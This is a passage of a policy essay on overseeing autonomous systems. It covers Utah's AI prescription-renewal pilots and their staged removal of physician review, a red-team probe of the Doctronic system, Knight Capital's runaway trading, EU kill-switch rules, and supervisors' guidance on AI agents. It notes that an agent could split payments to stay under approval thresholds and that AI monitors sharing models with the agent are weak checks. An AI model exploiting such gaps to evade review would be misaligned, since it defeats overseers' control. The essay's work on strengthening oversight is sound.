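The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft supports this objection. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. They had left many hazards open or unclassified. The safety case would have been their best chance of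 finding the flaw in time if they had treated it as a search for dangers.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. A new name would do little by itself, but length is a real problem because it can make an important assumption hard to find. Some safety engineers want each case to include "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the shuttle, one defeater would be that both safeguards miss the same person. The developer must then rule it out with evidence, change the design, or list it as a remaining doubt for the regulator to see.

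A developer can still choose defeaters that are easy to rebut, so an independent team should write some of them. The team could also prepare a counter-case, arguing as strongly as possible that the shuttle is unsafe. It needs access to failed tests and earlier versions, because a developer who shows only the final results can hide how many attempts it took to get them. The team also needs to be paid even if the regulator refuses the application.

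The regulator can also reduce the developer's freedom by setting the top claim and acceptance criteria before testing, choosing some of the tests itself, and requiring the company to report every collision on the track. The UN approach is valuable for this reason, because it lets the assessor choose confirmatory tests, but it works only if the authority has people who know enough to choose tests likely to expose weaknesses.

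These remedies are based more on reasoning and past accidents than on measurement. A hostile reviewer can also err by treating every remaining doubt as a reason to refuse. A regulator could test its assessors by planting known flaws in old safety cases, such as a scanner mounted too high to detect a person on the ground, and counting how many flaws they find and how many sound claims they wrongly reject.

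## Removing the reviewer in stages: AI prescribing in Utah

Even a convincing safety case leaves doubts that only real use can settle. A regulator can limit the risk of that use by keeping human review at first and removing it in stages as results come in.

Utah is trying to phase out doctors' review of prescriptions renewed by software. The state has published its first agreement, with the company Doctronic, along with some early results and its correspondence with the doctors who objected. Reviewing renewals before they are issued, then afterwards, then only by sample is a reasonable order. But so far Utah has mostly measured how often doctors agree with the software, which is a poor guide to whether it can be used without their review.

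### What Utah agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the 12-month agreement in October 2025. The published copy is headed "Draft Agreement" but has all three signatures. The service opened in December and charged patients $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

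Normally only a licensed practitioner may authorise a renewal. The Division agreed not to penalise Doctronic for letting software do it, and relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians solely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient. Federal law and privacy law still apply, and patients can still sue.

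Every renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases that physician may not have seen it before it reaches the pharmacy. Doctronic must also tell pharmacists when a renewal comes from an AI system, which matters because they can't tell from the name whether a doctor checked it.

The original drug list has 192 entries, from blood-pressure tablets and antidepressants to contraceptives and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a drug or change a dose. A request goes through five steps:

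1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software checks Surescripts, a network that carries dispensing records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a clinician.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and laboratory tests.
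5. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy or refers the patient to a physician.

The software must also refer a case if the information conflicts or the case is too complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. Most of these safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. If a patient doesn't know that her kidneys have deteriorated, the software can detect this only by requiring a recent blood test.

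Every month Doctronic must report how many requests the software accepted and refused, how many of those requests were reviewed by physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with the software. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about. The duty to report harm is weak, because a patient who starts bleeding six weeks after a renewal will go to a hospital, and the hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

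### Three phases and no pass mark

The signed agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after it has taken effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus the referred cases each quarter |

From the second phase onward the software acts alone, because its renewals take effect before a physician has reviewed them.

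Schedule B, the part of the agreement that contains Doctronic's plan, lists "benchmarks" for each phase but gives no figure for any of them. In the first phase, they are the share of requests the software approves, the share of its decisions that physicians agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. Without figures, none of these is an acceptance criterion. The approval rate also doesn't measure safety, since software that approved every request would score 100%.

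The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a clinical pilot typically has to meet a numeric agreement rate before moving to lighter monitoring, and that the public can read this standard in the published agreement. The agreements for some later pilots include such a standard, but the one Doctronic signed does not. The office must approve Doctronic's move to the second phase, but it can choose the standard after seeing the results.

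Accounts also differ on when the first phase ends. The signed agreement originally set the limit at 250 patients. Early accounts, including those in Becker's Hospital Review and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, put it at 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which is much stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since amended the agreement so that each group of medicines becomes eligible for the second phase once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group, which is close to what the press had described.

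The amendment is a clear improvement. Five of the 192 entries on the original list are drugs that prevent blood clots, and errors with them can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of 250 requests would have been for those five. If the new groups match the nine classes on the drug list, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before every group can advance.

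Even so, by the rule of three, a group with no harmful errors in 250 cases could still have a harmful error rate as high as 1.2%. The cases may also come from far fewer than 250 people. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

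In the second phase, a wrong renewal can reach the patient before a doctor reviews it. The sooner she reviews it, the more she can do, but Schedule B sets no deadline. With a deadline of one working day, she might still be able to phone the pharmacy before the patient collects the tablets.

In the third phase, physicians would see few of the software's mistakes. If they check a random 5% of renewals, the software would have to make about 14 bad renewals for an even chance that the sample includes one. With a 10% sample, it would have to make about seven. The physician would still have to recognise the mistake. Random samples are good for estimating how often common errors occur, but checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a small sample of the rest would be better for catching rare and serious ones.

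Schedule B also doesn't specify what results would return the software to an earlier phase. The office can add safeguards or cancel the pilot if results get worse, but officials would have to decide how bad the results must be to justify acting while the company and its patients waited.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months, when a physician was still reviewing every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

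Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The percentages are equivalent to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 needed more information |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 did not need a referral |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of the software's decisions. When they disagreed, the software had more often been too cautious than too lenient, which is the safer error.

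The results also include a higher figure of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians considered appropriate. The second physician looked only at cases where the first wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If another physician had also checked the 655 undisputed renewals and wanted more information about 9% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 596 of the 720 renewals, or 83%. The same software could score 83%, 91% or 97% depending on how the company counts, so a regulator should set the counting rule before the test.

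All these figures come from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians also judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the physician might see a record that looked complete and approve the renewal, and their shared error would be counted as a match. The state's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require physicians to reach their own decision before seeing the software's, so automation bias could hide further errors.

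The published results do not include an independent check, against patients' full medical records, of the renewals on which the AI and the reviewing physicians agreed. They also do not include a test of whether the physicians would catch errors deliberately planted in the cases they review.

The results are even less informative about rare harm. Without the number of cases, nobody can calculate how large a risk the results fail to rule out. A physician could also stop every doubtful renewal in this phase, so a lack of injured patients shows only that the software and the physician were safe together, not what would have happened without the physician.

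Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task, so the 99.2% and the pilot's 91% aren't directly comparable. But the lower figure in real use is a good reason to keep the reviewed phase even when a company has impressive results from elsewhere.

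Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but the five-month results wouldn't apply to the tuned version. The state has welcomed the software's caution and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it, but Doctronic has more reason to do so soon because every referral takes up a physician's time.

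### What a red team found

Ordinary patients' cases can't show what someone could do by deceiving the software. Becker's Hospital Review reported early concern that people with substance use disorders might try this. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported that an outside red team had tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities.

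The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops (conditions that force the software to halt) prevent it from releasing controlled substances. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where the software and the physician disagreed as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk.

This is reassuring about people seeking drugs to misuse, but less so about otherwise honest patients. Someone who has run out of tablets and can't face waiting for an appointment may deny a side effect or falsely claim to have had a blood test. Patients can deceive doctors in the same way. The office could test whether the software is easier to deceive by having actors tell the same false stories to the software and to clinicians.

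### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting, a new drug may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. Without that check, a patient could keep renewing the wrong treatment for years.

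The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and the officials also objected that the board should have acted in a public meeting.

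Because a physician was approving every renewal, patients were not yet relying on the software alone, which is a fair reason not to suspend the pilot. But it doesn't address the board's main worry, which was what would happen once the physician stopped. It also depends on the reviewing physician catching the software's errors, and nobody had measured whether that happened.

The board made the stronger argument about consultation, and the state has largely accepted it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now presents proposals to an AI working group that the board set up, and the agency that regulates the field must still approve each agreement. The board was less convincing when it implied that doctors carefully reassess patients at every refill. The office challenged that idea in a memorandum two weeks after the board's letter.

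### Do ordinary renewals rest on better information?

The memorandum, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued on May 6, concerns what Doctronic can't see. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed. A full health record may also show that a patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that a hospital stopped the drug last week. The office considered three options:

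- **Option A.** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B.** Doctronic must recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient may decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C.** Nothing changes.

The office chose Option B, partly because doctors also often renew prescriptions with limited information. A clinician covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests while barely looking at recent test results. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office thought that requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to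 a standard that several accepted services don't meet.

This is a fair point, because a doctor who never opens the record is no safer than software that can't open it. But the office admits it has little data on how closely clinicians review renewals, and it gives no error rate for them. If many of those renewals are harmful, matching them is a poor goal for the software.

The comparisons are also uneven, as the memorandum partly acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. An emergency refill covers a gap, while Doctronic can renew the same drug repeatedly. The office concedes that long-term records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is the kind of care Doctronic's patients need.

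The office's claim that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most is hard to accept. The same memorandum gives metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant. The office also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes laboratory tests for several drugs on it.

The office was right to worry about access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring records could exclude the people the service might help most. But Option A would have offered patients without a retrievable record a free telehealth appointment, and would have excluded only those who declined it. The memorandum gives no estimate of how many patients that would be.

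Option B could still produce the missing evidence. For patients who consent, a physician could decide on the renewal using only the information the software has, then open the full record and decide again. If the record changed only one decision in 1,000, the office's argument would be much stronger. If it changed one in 20, Utah should require records wherever they are available.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also weighs these risks against an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals can prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness. In its progress update, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

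The memorandum proposed tighter rules for some drugs, after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns:

| Drugs | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove them from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and refer the patient if any answer is yes; limit the first fill to 30 days; require current laboratory results and regular physician visits |
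| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; for long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These are good changes because they address specific ways a renewal could hurt someone. They may not go far enough, since ticagrelor is in the same class as clopidogrel on the drug list but isn't among the drugs that need extra checks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since confirmed that it removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. Its summary of the contract changes doesn't mention the other checks.

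### The pilots that followed

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, set the pass marks that Doctronic's lacked. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or controlled substances. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians review the first 250 requests before issue, and their agreement with the software must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 after issue, and agreement must exceed 99%. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. The software must refer any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania.

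In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, which could eventually lead to care plans and medicines that no human has reviewed (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). August AI's software renews prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic's does. The other two pilots go further because their software makes the first decision about treatment.

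Expect Fitness uses a patient's questionnaire answers to diagnose pelvic floor problems and plan exercises. Nolla Health's software scores acne from photographs of the face at five angles, then selects a cream or other topical medicine. It can issue first prescriptions as well as renewals.

Holland & Knight gives the most detailed description of Nolla's phases. In the first, two physicians review every prescription before it goes out. In the second, physicians review every case afterwards, and in the last they review a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no hard stops, meaning conditions that make a patient unsuitable for the drug.

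A separate rule for hard stops is a good idea because an average can hide one dangerous mistake among many harmless disagreements over which cream to use. But few patients may have a condition that should trigger a hard stop. If only ten do, software that misses one in ten such cases still has about a 35% chance of catching all ten. Nolla's reviewers could test this properly, without putting anyone at risk, by adding fictional patients who should trigger a hard stop.

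The pass marks vary without an obvious reason. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both Legion's mark and Nolla's, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. A lower mark for acne creams may be justified, since they can do less harm than most drugs, but that doesn't explain why software renewing blood thinners had no published mark. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by TechTarget, wants common standards for clinical AI, similar to those for licensing doctors. Utah's agreements with these companies are a good argument for at least a common way of counting how often reviewers agree with the software.

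If a fifth disagreement would delay Legion's pilot, a company that pays the reviewers has a reason to prefer physicians who rarely disagree. A physician who approved everything would produce a perfect agreement score, even if the AI made mistakes. The state should therefore choose the reviewers, or at least test them by planting errors in the cases they review.

| Pilot | Result needed for less review | Latest phase reported |
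|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in a medicine group, plus the office's approval | Phase one in August 2026 |
| Legion Health | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | Starts with review before issue; the state's summary gives no results |
| August AI | Benchmarks in its agreement | Starts with review before issue; announced in October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | Starts with review before issue; announced in October 2026 |
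| Expect Fitness | Benchmarks in its agreement | Starts with therapists reviewing its plans; announced in October 2026 |

Doctronic's 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it still had to decide on any continuation. A company may request up to two 12-month extensions, according to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

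Utah approved software that diagnoses and starts treatment before there were any reports of Doctronic renewing a prescription without prior review. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor quoted by TechTarget, warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor wins acceptance for a tool in one use and then expands it with less scrutiny. Doctronic's hope of adding injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss fits that concern. The October pilots fit it less well, because they are separate products that were each reviewed, and they start with low-risk treatments such as acne creams and exercises.

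The state has also tightened that review. Stevens reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) that the programme would include outside evaluators, and the office says they will vet new proposals. They would be most useful if they also checked each company's results before the company moved to a later phase.

### The federal position

Utah can waive only its own rules. State and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In January the agency had declined to comment on the pilot, saying it was outside its purview. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, said the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or later decide that such software needs its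 authorisation, Becker's Hospital Review reported.

The FDA's restraint could end under a later administration, and Holland & Knight point out that the federal rule requiring a prescription for certain drugs still applies. A company in another state would be unwise to treat the agency's silence as permission.

It also leaves Utah to judge the evidence alone. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require a trial like the one that came before the FDA's authorisation of software for diabetic eye disease. If the FDA stays out, the state's pass marks and independent checks are patients' main protection before the reviewer is removed.

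Congress could settle part of the question. According to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Representative David Schweikert's bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe FDA-approved drugs under federal conditions. State law would also have to authorise the technology to prescribe the drug involved. Utah's pilots might not meet that condition, because much of what the state has given these companies is a temporary promise not to enforce its rules. If the bill passed, a state that wanted to rely on it would be safer enacting a law that lists the drugs the software may prescribe.

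## Monitoring, stopping and answering for a system after it is permitted

Utah can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, but the agreement doesn't specify what result should lead officials to end it. A regulator that lets a system act alone should settle this beforehand. The regulator has to choose which warning signs to watch, what reading triggers action, how the company may update the system and how someone can stop it. It also needs rules for reporting incidents, withdrawing permission and paying for harm. People in financial markets have long experience of these tasks, because trading software sends orders faster than anyone can read them.

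### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated that function. When the market opened, customers' orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server and activated the old function. It should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the code that kept count years earlier, so it kept sending them. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer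 orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Engineers then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

Knight's software was not AI, but the same problem arises with any system that acts faster than people do. The firm lost about $10 million a minute, so it would have lost about $50 million while a supervisor spent five minutes working out what was happening. A rule already required brokers to control the risks of automated orders, but it had not ensured that Knight's controls worked. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

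### Choosing warning signs and thresholds

Useful warning signs appear early and are hard for the company to manipulate. On a trading desk, they include the number of orders, the size of the firm's positions and its losses. For prescription renewal, a sudden fall in the share of patients the software refers to doctors would quickly show that something had changed, but not whether the service had become worse. Checking a random sample of renewals against patients' full records takes longer but is a much better way to find out.

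Each sign needs a threshold and an action to take when it is reached. Suppose a clinic accepts harmful renewals in 1% of cases and has independent doctors check 500 random renewals a month, so it expects them to find five harmful ones. Suppose it investigates whenever they find ten or more. If the true rate is still 1%, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of months, and the clinic will have nearly a one in three chance of at least one false alarm a year. If the true rate triples, a month's check will trigger an investigation about 93% of the time, but if it only doubles, just over half the time.

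A false alarm is much more tolerable when it leads to an investigation than when it closes the service. The clinic could therefore investigate at ten harmful renewals and require the doctor's signature again at 15, a number that chance would produce in fewer than one month in a thousand if the rate were still 1%. It should act on a single case if the harm is serious enough, as when the software renews a drug that it must never renew.

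Monthly checks would have been useless to Knight. When harm can build up within minutes, the software itself has to enforce the threshold.

### The EU's limits on trading software

Since 2018, the EU's rules for investment firms have required this kind of automatic control. The regulator authorises the firm, and the firm must tell the regulator that it trades by algorithm, but the regulator does not approve each algorithm. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the detailed duties.

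Before using an algorithm or substantially updating it, the firm must test it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must keep its test environment separate from live trading. It must then start live trading within preset limits on, for example, the number of financial instruments, the size of orders and the number of trading venues. Every year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months.

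Once the algorithm is live, the firm's systems must check each order before it goes out:

- Price collars block orders too far from a set price.
- Maximum values and volumes block orders that are too large.
- Message limits block excessive numbers of orders, changes and cancellations.
- Execution throttles disable a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a designated person turns it back on.

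The limits on single orders would probably have done little to help Knight, whose trades averaged about 100 shares. Testing might not have helped either, because the new code worked where the technician had installed it. A throttle or an automatic cap on the firm's total position could have stopped the losses early.

Under these rules, the software handles ordinary orders without a person in the loop, but people must still supervise it and approve exceptions. The trader in charge and a separate risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

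This arrangement is a good model for other sectors where harm can accumulate. A prescription renewal service could halt automatically if it issued three times its usual number of renewals for one drug in an hour. But a limit on quantity can't detect a single renewal that is wrong for the patient, so the clinic would still need to check a sample of renewals.

### Controlling updates

Requiring a new approval for every update delays repairs, but an approval means little if the company can then change the system however it likes. The FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which Congress put into law in December 2022. A company submits the plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the company will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without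 a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

For software that detects diabetic eye disease, a plan might let the company retrain the model on more photographs from the approved camera, so that it can read more poor-quality images. Each new version would have to reach a set sensitivity and specificity on patients whose images the developers had not used. Teaching the software to detect glaucoma would fall outside the plan, because it would give the device a new medical purpose. The company would need to return to the FDA with evidence about glaucoma.

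If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, five permitted updates could reduce sensitivity from 87% to 82%. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally authorised, as well as with the one it replaces.

A plan that tests only the model would also miss an error like Knight's. Someone has to confirm which version is running on every machine, and test in advance whether going back to the old version is safe. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they are running, according to Nonalgorithmic.

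A system can also change without a new model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warns in its final guidance on AI that an AI agent's actions may change when it gains access to new tools or receives new prompts (reported in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). An agent here is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. When a bank gives its agent access to the payments system, that changes what the agent can do to customers far more than most retraining would, so the regulator should treat the new access as an update.

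### Keeping a way to stop the system

The EU's trading rules require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue they use. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach someone who does. This is sensible because a trader who would lose money by stopping may wait too long.

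Cancelling orders does not reverse trades already made. By the time Knight's software stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Much of the loss came from getting out of those positions. A plan for stopping a system therefore has to cover the problems and unfinished tasks it leaves behind. If a clinic switches off its prescription renewal software on a Friday evening, somebody must find the patients who will run out of tablets by Monday.

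The people responsible for shutting off a system should also practise doing it. *Stephen T independent response*, a comment on the FSB's draft guidance, cites a 2026 Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 American banking professionals. When asked where their institution was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose the procedures for shutting off a model and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. The survey doesn't show how many banks lack a working shut-off, since respondents were only choosing their weakest area, but it is a good reason for supervisors to ask banks to demonstrate one.

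Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* argues that strength in other areas should never make up for an untested emergency stop. The company has a commercial interest in more testing, but it is right about this. On an ordinary working day, a supervisor could ask a firm to stop a system in a realistic replica and measure the time from the alarm to the system's last action. At the rate Knight lost money, stopping after ten minutes instead of 30 seconds would have added about $95 million to the loss.

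### What financial supervisors said about AI agents in 2026

Automatic limits suit trading because a firm can count its shares and losses. An agent that investigates a suspicious payment, writes to the customer and releases the money can make mistakes that are harder to count. Having a person approve each step soon becomes impractical. If an agent makes 50,000 payments a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the bank needs more than 100 full-time reviewers.

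The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three discussions the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants thought agents challenged the concept of a human in the loop. Several doubted that firms could keep validating models by working out how each one turns inputs into outputs. Some wanted more testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes instead. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

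Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* treats these remarks as part of a "quiet admission" by supervisors and firms that human oversight can't keep up. But the Bank of England was summarising what firms had told it, and firms save money if they need fewer reviewers. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, an industry discussion forum, also thought keeping a human in the loop might become harder, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The Bank itself commits to much less in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which promises to monitor adoption closely and to act when justified. Its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

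In June 2026, the FSB proposed 12 practices for financial firms that use AI, addressed mainly to boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026). According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warned that agents could depart from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to step in quickly. Certavixx Technologies reports that the draft's controls for agents include prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, authorisation by two people for financial transactions, audit trails and kill switches.

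The FSB's final, non-binding guidance, published on October 15, recommends more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Under the guidance, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

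Approval triggers can make review manageable. If the bank in the example requires approval only for payments above €10,000, and these make up 1% of the total, one person can check all 500 in about eight hours. But the agent could still send 100 payments of €9,900 to the same wrong account, a total of €990,000, without triggering a review. A simple error in a loop could cause this, without any intent to evade review. Limiting individual payments is therefore not enough, just as a limit on order size would not have saved Knight, and the bank also needs a limit on the daily total for each recipient.

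Another option is to have one AI system monitor another. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* finds support for this in the FSB's draft. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026 that covers agents as well as older systems, Mondo Visione reports. Shaping Tomorrow says the toolkit describes IOSCO members already experimenting with AI that oversees other AI.

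A monitor of this kind can read all 50,000 payments, which no affordable team could. Certavixx Technologies objects that such a monitor is a weak check if it shares models, data or other dependencies with the system it monitors. A bank can measure this weakness with a seeded-error test. The test should include errors the agent has already made, because a similar model is most likely to repeat those.

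Neither the FSB nor IOSCO has shown how much oversight is enough. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), IOSCO's next step is to review how firms handle governance, disclosure, recordkeeping and reporting. American banks may have even less guidance for now. Shaping Tomorrow reports that the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators have excluded generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk, although they are preparing to ask the industry for information about such AI.

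### Reporting incidents

A supervisor can't correct faults it never hears about. Reporting rules differ in what triggers the duty to report and how fast the company must act.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU financial resilience rules | A major technology incident at a financial firm | Four hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it |
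| US order on automated driving | A serious crash, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it | Five days |
| FDA rules on medical devices | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to | 30 days, or five working days if it needs urgent action to prevent further serious harm |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | Usually 15 days, ten for a death, and two for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |

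The American driving order has the best reporting trigger because a company must report a crash if the system was on, whether or not the software was at fault. Investigators can work out the cause later. Under the AI Act, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. This gives the provider a reason to investigate slowly, although the 15-day deadline runs from when it learns of the incident. The duty won't matter in practice until the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

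Reports should also come from whoever sees the harm. Utah's monthly reports include only injuries that Doctronic learns about. The FDA's device rules avoid this gap by also requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. A state could ask emergency departments to record whether software had renewed the prescription for the drug involved.

### Withdrawing permission: the Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but here it added to her injuries.

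Cruise met the California DMV the next day. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned of the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Its two main grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise later hired concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Even on this more favourable account, the staff did not mention the dragging, the most important fact about the crash, and relied on the video to show it.

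Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. The fines were very small for a company that had spent billions of dollars, so losing the permit was a much more serious sanction.

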